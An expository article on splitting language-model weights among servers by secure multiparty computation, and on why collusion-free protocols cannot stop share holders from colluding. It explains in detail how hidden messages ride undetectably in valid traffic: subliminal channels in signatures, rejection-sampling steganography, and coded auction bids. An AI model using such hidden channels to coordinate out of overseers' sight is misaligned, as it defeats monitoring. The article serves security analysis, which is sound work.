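# Collusion-free and collusion-preserving protocols, and why they cannot stop holders of split model weights from colluding over outside channels

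## Splitting model weights between servers and what the security proofs assume

The weights of a language model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file that holds them can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control. To guard against this, the developer can split every weight into *weight shares* and give them to different *share holders*, so that no single machine holds the file. A weight share is useless alone, but enough shares of a weight can be combined to recover it. A share holder is a server together with the organisation that operates it. The share holders run the model jointly by *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), a kind of protocol that lets parties compute a function of their private inputs while revealing only the output.

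Share holders who pool enough pieces can reconstruct the weights. Security proofs for MPC assume that too few of them collude to do this. Since the mid-2000s, cryptographers have also built protocols that stop participants from using the protocol itself to coordinate. These protocols cannot stop share holders from colluding over outside channels, so a developer cannot rely on them to enforce the assumption.

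### Splitting one weight in two

Suppose a weight is stored as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and its value is 77. To split it, the developer draws a random number from the same range, say 200, and gives it to server A. Server B gets 77 − 200 = −123, which is 133 modulo 256 (arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 255). Adding the two shares gives 333, and subtracting 256 leaves 77.

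Server A's 200 carries no information about the weight. For each possible weight from 0 to 255, there is exactly one number that server B might hold, and all of these numbers are equally likely. The same is true of B's 133, so no amount of computing power would let either server recover the weight from its own number alone. Cryptographers call this *additive sharing*, and *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) uses it to split the weights of small language models between two servers.

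Additive sharing needs every piece to recover the secret, whereas threshold sharing can recover it from a subset. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold scheme in which the developer uses a polynomial of degree *t* whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each share holder a different point on the curve, away from zero. Any *t* + 1 of these points determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, while *t* or fewer fit every possible secret equally well.

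### Running the model on shares

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Suppose both servers know the input, and it is 3. Server A computes 200 × 3 = 600, which is 88 modulo 256. Server B computes 133 × 3 = 399, which is 143 modulo 256. The results add up to 231, which equals 77 × 3. Neither server sent the other anything. The same method works for a whole matrix of weights, since a matrix product consists of many such products and sums.

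This stops working once the input is secret too. Users may want to keep their prompts private, and even with a public prompt, the first layer's outputs exist only as shares, because opening them would leak information about the weights. If the weight is *w* = *w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub> and the input is *x* = *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub>, their product contains the terms *w*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>B</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>, each of which needs one number from each server.

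The usual remedy is a *Beaver triple*, after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before the run, a dealer gives the servers shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c* = *ab*. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *w*, and its share of *b* from its share of *x*, and the servers exchange the results. Both now know the masked values ε = *w* − *a* and δ = *x* − *b*, and the product they want is

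*wx* = *c* + ε*b* + δ*a* + εδ.

Each term on the right is either public or a shared number multiplied by a public one, so each server can compute its share of the answer without further messages. With *a* = 50 and *b* = 19, *c* is 950, or 182 modulo 256. The servers open ε = 77 − 50 = 27 and δ = 3 − 19 = −16, or 240 modulo 256. The right side is then 182 + 513 + 12,000 + 6,480 = 19,175, which is 231 modulo 256, as before.

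The masked values give nothing away as long as the servers use each mask once. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, a fast two-server system for running language models, spell out the cost of reuse: if two secrets get the same mask, the difference between the two published numbers equals the difference between the secrets. So the servers must send each other a steady stream of fresh, random-looking numbers. (Random-looking numbers are also a good place to hide a message, which is why much of the cryptography on collusion exists.)

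Nonlinear steps, such as the functions that turn scores into probabilities or damp negative values, are slower than linear ones because they require comparisons on numbers split between the servers and several rounds of messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute over 77% of the running time to such steps.

### What a security proof promises

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an *ideal functionality*, an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that takes in the weight shares and the prompt, runs the model in private and returns only the answer. The real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the ideal functionality.

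The proof constructs a *simulator*, an algorithm that receives only what the corrupt parties would receive in the ideal world and produces a fake record of the protocol that no feasible test can distinguish from a real one. If a simulator exists, the attacker could have generated such messages without running the protocol, so the real messages taught the attacker nothing more. In the multiplication above, the numbers that server A receives from server B carry a random mask that A does not know, so the simulator can draw random numbers instead. The proof in Ma and colleagues has this form, and their theorem covers an attacker who controls either one of the two servers but no other party.

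Parties who work together may learn more than any of them could alone, so a protocol has to protect the remaining parties' inputs even when some subset colludes (Escudero, 2022, *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*). The standard way to model this is to put all the corrupt parties under one attacker, called a *monolithic adversary*, who sees everything they see and directs everything they do.

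Assuming that a single attacker controls all the corrupt servers is the cautious choice for privacy, since a protocol that withstands perfectly coordinated attackers also withstands badly coordinated ones. But under this assumption, a secret message from one corrupt server to another is not a breach, because the attacker already knew its contents. A protocol could therefore carry unlimited hidden traffic between corrupt servers and still satisfy the standard definition. To treat such traffic as a failure, cryptographers had to replace the single attacker with split adversaries, one for each corrupt party.

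The standard definition also places no limit on what honest parties see, as Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky point out in *MPC with Friends and Foes*. If an honest party learns something about another honest party's private input, the definition does not count that as a violation. Their paper is about MPC in general, but for split weights this means that an operator who follows every rule and keeps whatever happens to arrive counts as honest.

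### Where the guarantee ends

Every such theorem covers coalitions only up to a certain size. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2014) gives the thresholds for the protocol that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson published in 1988. With *n* parties, of whom *t* are corrupt, the protocol is secure for *t* < *n*/2 if the corrupt parties are *semi-honest*, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. If they are *malicious* and may send whatever they like, it is secure for *t* < *n*/3. With five share holders, the protocol therefore tolerates two semi-honest colluders or one malicious one. Other protocols tolerate corruption of all but one party, but they rely on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard, and they let a corrupt party halt the run.

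When more share holders collude than the threshold allows, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its premise is false. If three of the five points determine the polynomial, three holders who pool their weight shares can recover the model. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) write in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that at this point "security completely collapses", and that the party who dealt out the shares normally cannot tell that it happened.

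A developer can raise the threshold so that a theft needs more conspirators. That may be well worth doing, but the security proof still assumes that fewer holders than the threshold will collude. Existing systems for language models also tend to make generous assumptions about how the parties behave. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems for running models on hidden data and found that 55 assume semi-honest parties, while only four allow for malicious ones.

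### Three routes between share holders

"Collusion" covers several things, and a protocol designer can affect only some of them. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) draws the relevant distinctions, with games and economic mechanisms in mind, such as a poker game whose dealer the players need not fully trust. Applying these distinctions to weight shares is a small inference.

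Servers that hold shares of the weights can communicate through the protocol's own messages. When the protocol allows several valid messages, a corrupt server can pick one whose first bit is the bit it wants to send, and the run still looks normal to everyone else.

Operators can also communicate through the computed function. If one operator may submit prompts and another may read the answers, the first can send the second any text by asking the model to repeat it. The ideal functionality would also deliver that text, so no protocol that computes the same function can prevent this. The developer would have to change who may submit prompts and who may read answers. Answers can also reveal something about the weights without any collusion. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, lists the theft of proprietary weights through the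 ordinary query interface among the known attacks.

Finally, **outside channels** are all the ways of communicating that are not part of the protocol. Two operators might talk on the phone, exchange disks, or share a contractor who has the passwords to both servers.

A standard MPC proof places no limits on communication between corrupt parties, because it already treats them as a single, monolithic adversary with perfect communication from the start.

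### What it costs to run a language model this way

People can run language models on shares, but slowly. A November 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues credits a three-server system called PUMA with the first test on a model of 7 billion parameters, which took about five minutes per token (a word or a fragment of one). That measurement dates from 2023. Later systems are faster, although the published times are for quite different conditions. The first three rows below give figures from an October 2026 audit by Das and colleagues, with their projections to a model of 70 billion parameters. The last row comes from Ma and colleagues.

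| System and year | Servers | Model size | Published time | Projected to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | three | 7 billion | 164 s per token | about 27 min |
| SIGMA, 2024 | two and a dealer | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s per pass, without preparation | about 115 s |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | two | 7 billion | 832 s per token | about 2.3 h |
| FuseFSS, 2026 | two and a dealer | 7–8 billion | 5.6–10.6 s per pass, without preparation | not given |

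PUMA's time is lower here than in the survey because Das and colleagues time only the second token, which excludes the work of reading the prompt. For BumbleBee, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token instead of nearly fourteen. Disagreements like this are normal in the field. Das and colleagues judged only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems to be directly comparable.

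The FuseFSS figures are the most encouraging, but they are for a single pass, meaning one run of the model over an input of 16 to 64 tokens. Each pass also uses up 69 to 160 gigabytes of random key material, which a dealer has to prepare and the servers can never reuse. If every token of a 300-token answer needed as much time and key material as the least demanding of these passes, the answer would take 28 minutes and about 20 terabytes of keys. A system that stored its earlier work could do better. On the same machines the older SIGMA took 6.1 to 12.5 seconds, so most of FuseFSS's improvement over SIGMA's 2024 figures must come from something other than the new method, probably newer graphics processors and shorter inputs.

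Ma and colleagues protect the user's prompt but treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. Hiding the weights as well would presumably be slower, since multiplying by a weight is faster when the weight is not itself split into shares. Independent organisations that hold shares will also seldom keep their machines in the same place, and distance slows the protocol. For BERT-base, a small older model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds on their own machines but projected 9.94 seconds over a wide-area link.

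According to Das and colleagues, the largest model anyone has run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while models in production have passed a trillion. They estimate that protected inference on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary inference, which takes tens of milliseconds per token. Splitting weights by MPC therefore looks feasible today for a small model whose users can tolerate long waits, but not for a frontier model serving the public.

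Speed may well improve, but faster hardware won't remove the need to assume that the servers don't collude. Zhang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both assume two "non-colluding" servers, as most of this literature does, and leave whoever deploys the system to find such servers and keep them from colluding. A developer can write contracts that forbid collusion, or choose operators who distrust each other. Could a protocol instead make it impossible for share holders to collude?

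## How valid protocol messages can carry hidden information

A protocol meant to stop share holders from colluding must at least prevent them from exchanging secret messages through it. Inspecting the traffic is not enough to ensure this, because a valid protocol message can contain a hidden one that only an accomplice can read.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories illustrated the problem in 1983 with a story about two accomplices in separate cells. The warden lets them write to each other if his agents carry the letters and he can read everything in them. He hopes to pass off a forged letter as genuine. The prisoners accept, but insist on authenticating their letters so they can spot forgeries. To plan an escape, they have to hide a message in letters that look innocent to the warden. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a *subliminal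 channel*.

The idea of hiding information in valid protocol messages came out of arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol that the United States was considering in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union check how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. The messages had to carry digital signatures that the Soviet side could verify and the American side could not forge. Ten bits hidden in such a signature could have identified a silo, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 cases.

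*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) starts with a one-bit channel. Suppose every text has two valid encryptions, and the warden's key decrypts both to the same text. The sender uses the first to signal 0 and the second to signal 1. The warden decrypts the message and finds only the agreed text. The accomplice, who knows both encryption keys, encrypts that text with each and checks which result matches the message received.

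Signatures can hold much more. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret number *u*, and a prime *p* and a base *ω* are public. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a fresh random number *r*, computes *x* = *ω*<sup>*r*</sup> modulo *p*, and solves

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (modulo *p* − 1)

for *y*. The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Nobody else ever sees *r*, so the signer can put a hidden message in its place, and an accomplice who knows *u* can solve the same equation for *r*.

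For a small example, let *p* = 11, *ω* = 2 and *u* = 3, and let the visible message be 1 and the hidden one 9. Then *x* is 2<sup>9</sup> = 512, or 6 modulo 11. The equation becomes 1 = 18 + 9*y* modulo 10, which gives *y* = 7. The signature (6, 7) passes the usual check. The accomplice, who knows *u*, solves 1 = 18 + 7*r* modulo 10 and recovers the hidden message, 9. With a 2,048-bit prime, a single signature could hide roughly 2,000 bits, but knowing *u* also lets the accomplice sign in the sender's name.

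### Drawing messages until one fits

The textbook method, *rejection sampling*, works with almost any kind of message and does not require the sender to give away a signing key. The two accomplices agree beforehand on a secret key for a *keyed hash*, a function that turns any message into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. To send *b* hidden bits, the sender

1. produces a valid protocol message in the ordinary way, with fresh random numbers;
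2. computes its keyed hash and looks at the first *b* bits;
3. sends the message if these are the wanted bits, and otherwise throws it away and starts again.

The accomplice hashes each message it receives and reads the first *b* bits of the hash. If the sender wants to transmit 01, and the hashes of four successive drafts begin with 11, 00, 10 and 01, it sends the fourth draft.

Each draft fits with probability 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>, so the sender needs 2<sup>*b*</sup> tries on average. Eight bits cost about 256 tries, and 16 messages with eight bits each carry 128 bits, the length of a common encryption key. Spreading the key over more messages makes the work cheaper:

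| Hidden bits per message | Average tries per message | Messages for a 128-bit key | Tries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 128 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8 | 524,288 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4 | 17 billion |

If each try takes 50 microseconds, the eight-bit version needs a fifth of a second of computing in total, and the 32-bit version needs about ten days.

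A sender cannot do much better without knowing more about how the messages are built. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that a sender who can only draw messages needs at least about 2<sup>*b*</sup>/(2*e*) draws to send *b* bits reliably and secretly. For eight bits, that minimum is about 47 draws instead of 256. The bound does not apply to Simmons's signatures, because the signer knows their structure and can write the hidden message directly into the random number.

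The same loop works on ordinary public-key encryption. Catalano, Giunta and Migliaro, in *Generic Anamorphic Encryption, Revisited*, note that rejection sampling can hide bits in any encryption scheme that meets the basic standard of security. *Anamorphic* encryption is meant to keep a second message private even from an authority that can demand the decryption keys. In slides for the Eurocrypt conference, Migliaro (2025) describes the steps as encrypting, checking the keyed function and retrying. Each extra hidden bit doubles the number of tries, so the number of hidden bits per ciphertext can grow only with the logarithm of the security parameter (roughly, the key length). *Anamorphic Encryption with CCA Security* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) aims to extend the idea to schemes that withstand attackers who can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted.

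### Why a warden cannot detect it

The loop was already familiar when *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) analysed it. Steganography is hiding the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. The paper added a definition of secrecy and a proof. In the definition, a warden may draw as many ordinary messages as he likes for comparison, and may even choose the hidden text. He must then tell whether the messages he sees are ordinary or contain hidden text.

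The proof first assumes that the accomplices share a truly random function, which assigns a coin flip to every possible message. If messages practically never repeat, redrawing until the coin flip matches the wanted bit does not favour any message over another, so the messages they send look like ordinary traffic. The proof then replaces the random function with the keyed hash. If this change let a warden notice a difference, the warden could also distinguish the keyed hash from a random function, which a good keyed hash rules out.

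Other researchers later found a flaw in the first published analysis, and Hopper and colleagues used a different construction in their full version. Dedić and colleagues then reanalyzed the original method. If the sender transmits ℓ messages with *b* hidden bits each, and every message contains *h* bits of randomness, the warden's advantage over guessing is at most about ℓ<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>2*b* − *h*</sup>. For the 16 messages above, with 256 bits of randomness in each, this bound is 2<sup>−232</sup>, which is negligible.

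Hopper and colleagues also showed that secure steganography exists exactly when *one-way functions* do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on these functions, so if a warden could always detect hidden messages, the protocol's own encryption could not be secure either.

The result does rest on assumptions:

- The accomplices share a secret key from the start.
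- Every message has more than one bit of *minimum entropy*, which means that even the likeliest message has a probability below one half.
- The sender can draw independent messages from exactly the right distribution, as often as needed.
- The warden only watches. If he could replace each message with a fresh draw of his own, he would destroy whatever it contained.

Hopper and colleagues call the third assumption the weakest point of their constructions, since a person can hardly write 256 independent versions of their next email. For a server running a cryptographic protocol, this assumption is the easiest to meet, because the server can run the same program again with new random numbers.

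### The randomness paradox

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) explain in *Collusion-Free Protocols* why it seems impossible to design a secure protocol with too little randomness to hide messages. Hidden messages are provably undetectable once the traffic contains a small amount of randomness, and every secure protocol needs a lot of it. Even encrypting a single "yes" or "no" with a public key requires randomness, because otherwise an eavesdropper could encrypt both words and see which result matches. Dishonest parties can hide messages in this same randomness. Lepinski and colleagues conclude that a protocol can still prevent hidden messages, though not detect them, by fixing all the random choices before the parties know anything worth telling.

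How much hidden information a protocol's messages can carry depends on who picks the random numbers. The following application to weight shares is an inference. When two servers multiply with a Beaver triple, the dealer picks the masks, so each server has only one correct number to send, and any other would spoil the result. But in the protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, each server picks its own random numbers for every multiplication, and it can redraw them until the resulting message carries the information it wants to hide. Servers with a private link to each other don't need to hide information this way, because nobody else can see what they send. As Lepinski and colleagues point out, a protocol meant to prevent collusion therefore cannot run over private channels alone.

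### When a trusted third party is safer

Cryptographers usually regard a secure protocol as equivalent to a trusted third party, except that nobody has to trust anyone. This equivalence fails when players can hide information in the protocol's messages. In a poker game with an honest dealer, suppose each player sits in a sealed room and can only tell the dealer what to bet or which cards to exchange. Two cheats can still signal a little through their bets, but they cannot tell each other their hands. If the players instead shuffle and deal by exchanging encrypted messages, the cheats can hide descriptions of their hands in those messages. There are 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, so 22 bits are enough to identify one, and a cheat who can hide eight bits in each message needs three messages. The cryptographer Claude Crépeau asked in 1985 whether a poker protocol could completely prevent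 a coalition from doing this, and the question stayed open for twenty years.

Sealed-bid auctions have the same weakness when a protocol replaces the trusted auctioneer. With an auctioneer, each bidder submits a sealed bid and learns only the result. Bidders who run a protocol may first have to exchange random-looking data such as public keys, and one of them can use that data to tell another what it intends to bid. Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, made this argument in 2008 about radio spectrum auctions run by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Bidders might reasonably want a protocol to replace the FCC because they fear an insider will leak their bids, but a carelessly designed protocol would undo the rules the FCC wrote to keep bidders from coordinating.

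Firms have hidden messages in valid bids. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines an open auction of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bidders could name any whole-dollar amount, and some used the last three digits to identify a market. For example, US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid since round 24. McLeod had to raise its earlier bid by $58,000 to retake Waterloo. It bid for Rochester once more, US West responded by bidding $62,378 on another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

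Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 such bouts of retaliation, 23 of them with coded digits. In 19 of the 37, the signalling bidder soon won the licence it wanted. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks open to firms of every size, these six paid $2.50 per resident, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

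Cramton and Schwartz stress that the evidence is circumstantial, and prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won by signalling. They suspect that bidders signalled mostly where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation kept prices down elsewhere. The signals were part of the public bids, so even a perfectly trusted auctioneer would have passed them on. The case shows that bidders will readily use a few spare digits to signal when money is at stake. A cryptographic protocol would give them far more room to do so, and nobody could find the signals by searching the record afterwards.

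The FCC responded by removing the spare digits. From its sixteenth auction on, bidders had to click on one of a few preset amounts, typically nine, so the amount of a bid could carry just over three bits of information. In 2008 it also hid the bidders' identities during an auction. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compared four large auctions and found signs that the new rules limited collusion, although the licences and the industry had changed over the same years.

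### Why cryptographers left the problem alone

Simmons's work led to a line of research on signatures, but for two decades hardly anyone studied hidden channels in multiparty protocols. Alwen, Katz and colleagues gave the likely reason in their 2009 paper, *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*. Protocol designers plan for the worst case, a "monolithic" adversary in which dishonest parties are already coordinating outside the protocol, so closing a hidden channel would not stop them.

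But the worst case doesn't fit every setting. Alwen and colleagues give the example of a large network that picks parties at random to run a protocol together. These parties may never have met and may have no other way to reach each other, so the protocol itself could make their collusion possible. Interest revived when cryptographers began to apply their protocols to games and auctions, whose rules make sense only if the players act separately.

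A dishonest party can also signal without varying its random numbers. It can quit the protocol early and use the round in which it quits as a signal. It can delay its messages by amounts that an accomplice knows how to interpret. Lepinski and colleagues mention timing, along with winking and coughing, as a channel their own protocol leaves open. The party can also choose inputs that carry information, as the spectrum bidders did.

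## Protocols that allow only one valid message at each step

A party can hide information in a message only if it could have sent a different one. Lepinski and colleagues used this fact to build the first general protocols that block hidden messages. Once a player has chosen a move in the game, the other players accept exactly one message and stop the run if they receive any other. To prove that this works, Lepinski and colleagues first had to define what it means for a protocol to give cheating players no new way to coordinate.

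### Players in Faraday cages

As usual in MPC, the definition compares the real protocol with an ideal version of the game run by a trusted party. In this ideal version, however, each player sits in a *Faraday cage*, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with the trusted party. On their turn, players can send a move or a signal to abort. The trusted party then updates the state of the game and tells each player only what the rules allow them to know, such as which cards they drew.

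Dishonest players who are kept apart can still signal a little through their bets. The definition of a collusion-free protocol allows this, because an honest dealer would also pass on the bets.

The ideal version also lets players talk freely before and after the game. Cheats can agree on strategies, codes and random numbers beforehand and compare everything they saw afterwards. Lepinski and colleagues argue that no protocol can prevent what players do outside it, so the ideal version should not rule this out.

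The real version has no trusted party. Each player has a program that turns moves into protocol messages and incoming messages back into cards and bets. At any moment, the players can use only the channels that the protocol specifies for that moment. The definition therefore assumes that something other than the protocol isolates the players during the game.

The protocol has to let players choose their moves as they play, because a complete poker strategy would take more symbols to write down than there are elementary particles in the universe. If players could write down their complete strategies in advance, there would be a trivial solution. They could commit to these strategies and run one ordinary secure computation on them, with no decisions left to make along the way.

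### A separate simulator for each cheat

A protocol is *collusion-free* if cheating players can achieve no more with it than they could in an ideal version that isolates them from one another. More exactly, for any group of cheating players that leaves out at least one player, and any efficient attack programs its members run, there must be a matching set of simulators in the ideal version, one for each member and each isolated from the others. No efficient test may be able to distinguish the two versions by what the cheating players saw and how the game went.

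The definition models split adversaries by using a separate simulator for each corrupted player, instead of the single simulator of an ordinary MPC proof. Each simulator sees only what the trusted party sends to its own player, and the simulators cannot communicate with each other during the game.

Splitting the simulator creates a problem because all players hear the same broadcasts, so their records of a real run agree bit for bit. Separate simulators would each have to invent this same record without knowing what the trusted party told the others, which seems impossible. Lepinski and colleagues solve this with an efficient *reconciliation function*, which combines the simulators' outputs into one joint record after the game. It represents cheaters who meet afterwards to share what they saw. If the function can produce the joint record from what the isolated players knew, then the cheaters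 learned nothing more about the honest players' strategies from the real messages.

The definition covers a single run of one game and assumes the cheating players are fixed in advance. Any number of players may cheat, as long as at least one is honest. Before the trusted party delivers a piece of information, it asks all the players whether they object. A single objection ends the game for everyone, so honest players may end up with no result.

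In 2009, Alwen and colleagues pointed out a weakness in definitions, such as the 2005 one, that let each simulator depend on the attack programs of all the cheats. If the cheats are supposed to be independent, the simulator for one should not depend on another's program. Alwen and colleagues therefore required a fixed procedure for each player that builds the simulator from that player's attack program alone. Their definition, for networks with an honest party in the middle, also remains meaningful when every player cheats. The weakness in the earlier definitions seems less serious when the cheats have met before the game, since they may already know each other's programs.

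### Fixing the random choices before the game

A secure protocol needs randomness, so Lepinski and colleagues confine it to a first phase that ends before anyone receives a card. Cheating players can hide as many messages as they like in this phase, but they don't yet know anything about the game that they could not have discussed beforehand.

The first phase builds on a general MPC protocol that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1987. It has four steps:

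1. The players jointly generate secret keys and long random strings for each player. They do this on shares, so nobody sees the results yet.
2. They publish the matching public keys, along with a *commitment* to each secret. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it.
3. Each player now holds one share of every other player's secrets. The players put these shares into paper envelopes, address them, and lay them all on the table. Only then may anyone open an envelope. If somebody opens one early, the others abort.
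4. The players combine the shares they receive to obtain their own secrets, and check them against the commitments.

The players then play the game by broadcast alone. Its state, such as the order of the deck, exists only as shares. For every move, the players run one computation to update the state, then one per player to give that player the information they may see. A game with five players therefore needs six computations per move.

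These computations still use random numbers, but each player must take them from the string fixed in the first phase and prove it. Once a player has chosen a move, it determines every message they send. The other players cannot predict these messages, but they can check that each is the only valid one. Lepinski and colleagues call this property *verifiable uniqueness*.

### Proofs that can take only one form

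Players give *zero-knowledge proofs* to show that they used the right random numbers without revealing them. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. The *witness* is the secret information that makes the statement true, such as the number inside an encrypted message.

Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs are randomised, so a dishonest participant can hide messages in them. Lepinski, Micali and shelat, in *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, give the example of an auctioneer who sells several prints of the same etching in turn. The bidders encrypt their bids, and the auctioneer proves who won each print without revealing any amounts. Even under close watch, a dishonest auctioneer could produce a proof whose first 20 bits match those of the winning bid, which would give an accomplice among the bidders an advantage in the next round.

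A promise from the auctioneer to derive all random numbers from one short seed would not help, because nobody could check that the auctioneer kept it. The bidders need a proof with only one acceptable version, which Lepinski and colleagues call a *unique zero-knowledge proof*.

The construction relies on square roots in modular arithmetic. The prover publishes a number *x*, the product of two secret primes, and much of the proof consists of showing that certain numbers are squares modulo *x*. The prover does this by giving a square root, but a square typically has four. If *x* is 21, for example, the number 4 has the roots 2, 5, 16 and 19. A prover free to pick any of the four could hide two bits in the choice.

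The proof system therefore accepts only one of the four roots. The root must be smaller than *x*/2, and its *Jacobi symbol*, a value of 1 or −1 that anyone can compute, must be 1. In the example, 5 and 16 have the Jacobi symbol 1, and only 5 is smaller than 10.5, so the verifier rejects the other three roots even though they are also correct.

This construction shows that unique proofs are possible, but using it would be extremely cumbersome. With a 2,048-bit *x*, the initial check that the prover's key is well formed would require at least about 17 million roots, or more than four gigabytes. For the collusion-free protocol, Lepinski and colleagues use a different version that supports only a limited amount of proving, which is enough for a finite game.

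Even if each witness gives only one valid proof, the prover can choose between proofs when the statement has several witnesses. Suppose the statement is that a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Swapping the colours in one solution gives five more, and each of the six gives a different proof. The prover must therefore be able to find only one witness for the statement. Cryptographic statements often meet this condition. In many encryption schemes, for example, a ciphertext can decrypt to only one message.

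### Why the players need envelopes

Anyone who knows a prover's secret proof key can read the witness from the proof, so an accomplice with this key could learn the prover's secrets from proofs that look valid to everyone else. The protocol therefore has to give each player a key that no accomplice knows, even if the colluding players planned together.

Players cannot generate their own keys, because a cheating player could agree on one with an accomplice beforehand. They cannot generate the keys jointly by broadcast either, because the shares of a player's key would have to be encrypted, and the accomplice might already know how to decrypt them.

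Paper envelopes solve the problem. At least one honest player puts an unpredictable share into an envelope that only the recipient reads. The recipient cannot pass the share on in another envelope, because all the envelopes are already on the table by then. Ordinary private lines would not be safe, since a cheat could receive a share on one line and forward it on another. Lepinski and colleagues note that a single round in which all private messages arrive at the same time would also work.

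After this, a cheat can leak the key only through moves in the game. In draw poker, players choose which of their five cards to replace. There are 32 possible choices, so each can carry five bits. The moves in a finite game can carry only a fixed number of bits, while the players can make their keys as long as they like. Twenty leaked bits can improve an accomplice's chance of breaking a key by a factor of at most 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, and the players can make up for that with a somewhat longer key.

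The scheme also needs an honest player to check every message. If all the honest players are "out to lunch", in the words of *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, a dishonest player can announce the key.

### What is possible and what is not

Lepinski and colleagues proved one positive theorem and three negative ones. In the table, an action is public if everyone learns of it as soon as a player takes it.

| Theorem | Games | Channels | Collusion-free protocol |
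|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all finite games with public actions | broadcast and envelopes | exists, if trapdoor permutations exist |
| 2 | some finite games with public actions | broadcast only | impossible |
| 3 | some games of unlimited length with public actions | broadcast and envelopes | impossible |
| 4 | some finite games with private actions | broadcast and envelopes | impossible |

A *trapdoor permutation* is a scrambling function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist. Poker is a finite game with public actions, so by Theorem 1 there can be a poker protocol that gives a coalition no extra help, which answers Crépeau's question from 1985.

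### Three cards and two cheats

The proof of Theorem 2 uses a guessing game with three players. The trusted party secretly shows player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of the first card, then player 2 guesses the second and player 3 the third. The trusted party then announces who was right.

Suppose players 1 and 2 cheat. If a single attacker controls both, the attacker sees all the cards, and both players guess correctly every time. If they are kept apart, player 2 hears only whether player 1 said "red" or "black". If player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 learns nothing about the second card from this word and is right only half the time.

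Player 1 could use the guess to signal the second card instead, but would then often be wrong about the first. Whatever they agree on, player 2 has one fixed answer to "red" and one to "black", so they can both be right for at most two of the four possible colour combinations, or half of all games.

Now suppose the players replace the trusted party with a protocol that uses only broadcast. Before the game, the two cheats agree on a long random string. Each then runs a copy of the same attack program, which takes its random numbers from the string and reads every broadcast message. Both copies get the same inputs, so they stay in the same state. When either cheat has to send a message, that player sends the one the program produces for them.

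In this way, the cheats act as one attacker without exchanging hidden messages. Player 1's cards may arrive encrypted, but the program made the decryption key from the shared string, so player 2's copy of the program can decrypt them too. Both cheats guess correctly every time. No broadcast protocol for this game can prevent this, even if it allows only one valid message at each step. An envelope prevents it because player 1 then receives something that player 2's copy of the program does not.

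### Why long games and private moves fail

If the game can go on indefinitely, player 1 can eventually reveal everything that was in the envelopes. For Theorem 3, Lepinski and colleagues use a game in which player 1 decides after each round whether to play another, and the results are announced only at the end. Suppose player 1 received 1,000 bits in envelopes. In each of the first 1,000 rounds, player 1 guesses "red" if the next bit from the envelopes matches the next bit of a random string agreed with player 2, and "black" otherwise. These guesses look random to the honest player. After 1,000 rounds, player 2 knows all the bits, and from then on both cheats can guess correctly every time.

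A protocol could supply new envelopes during the game, but a cheating player could then put a note about the cards into one of them.

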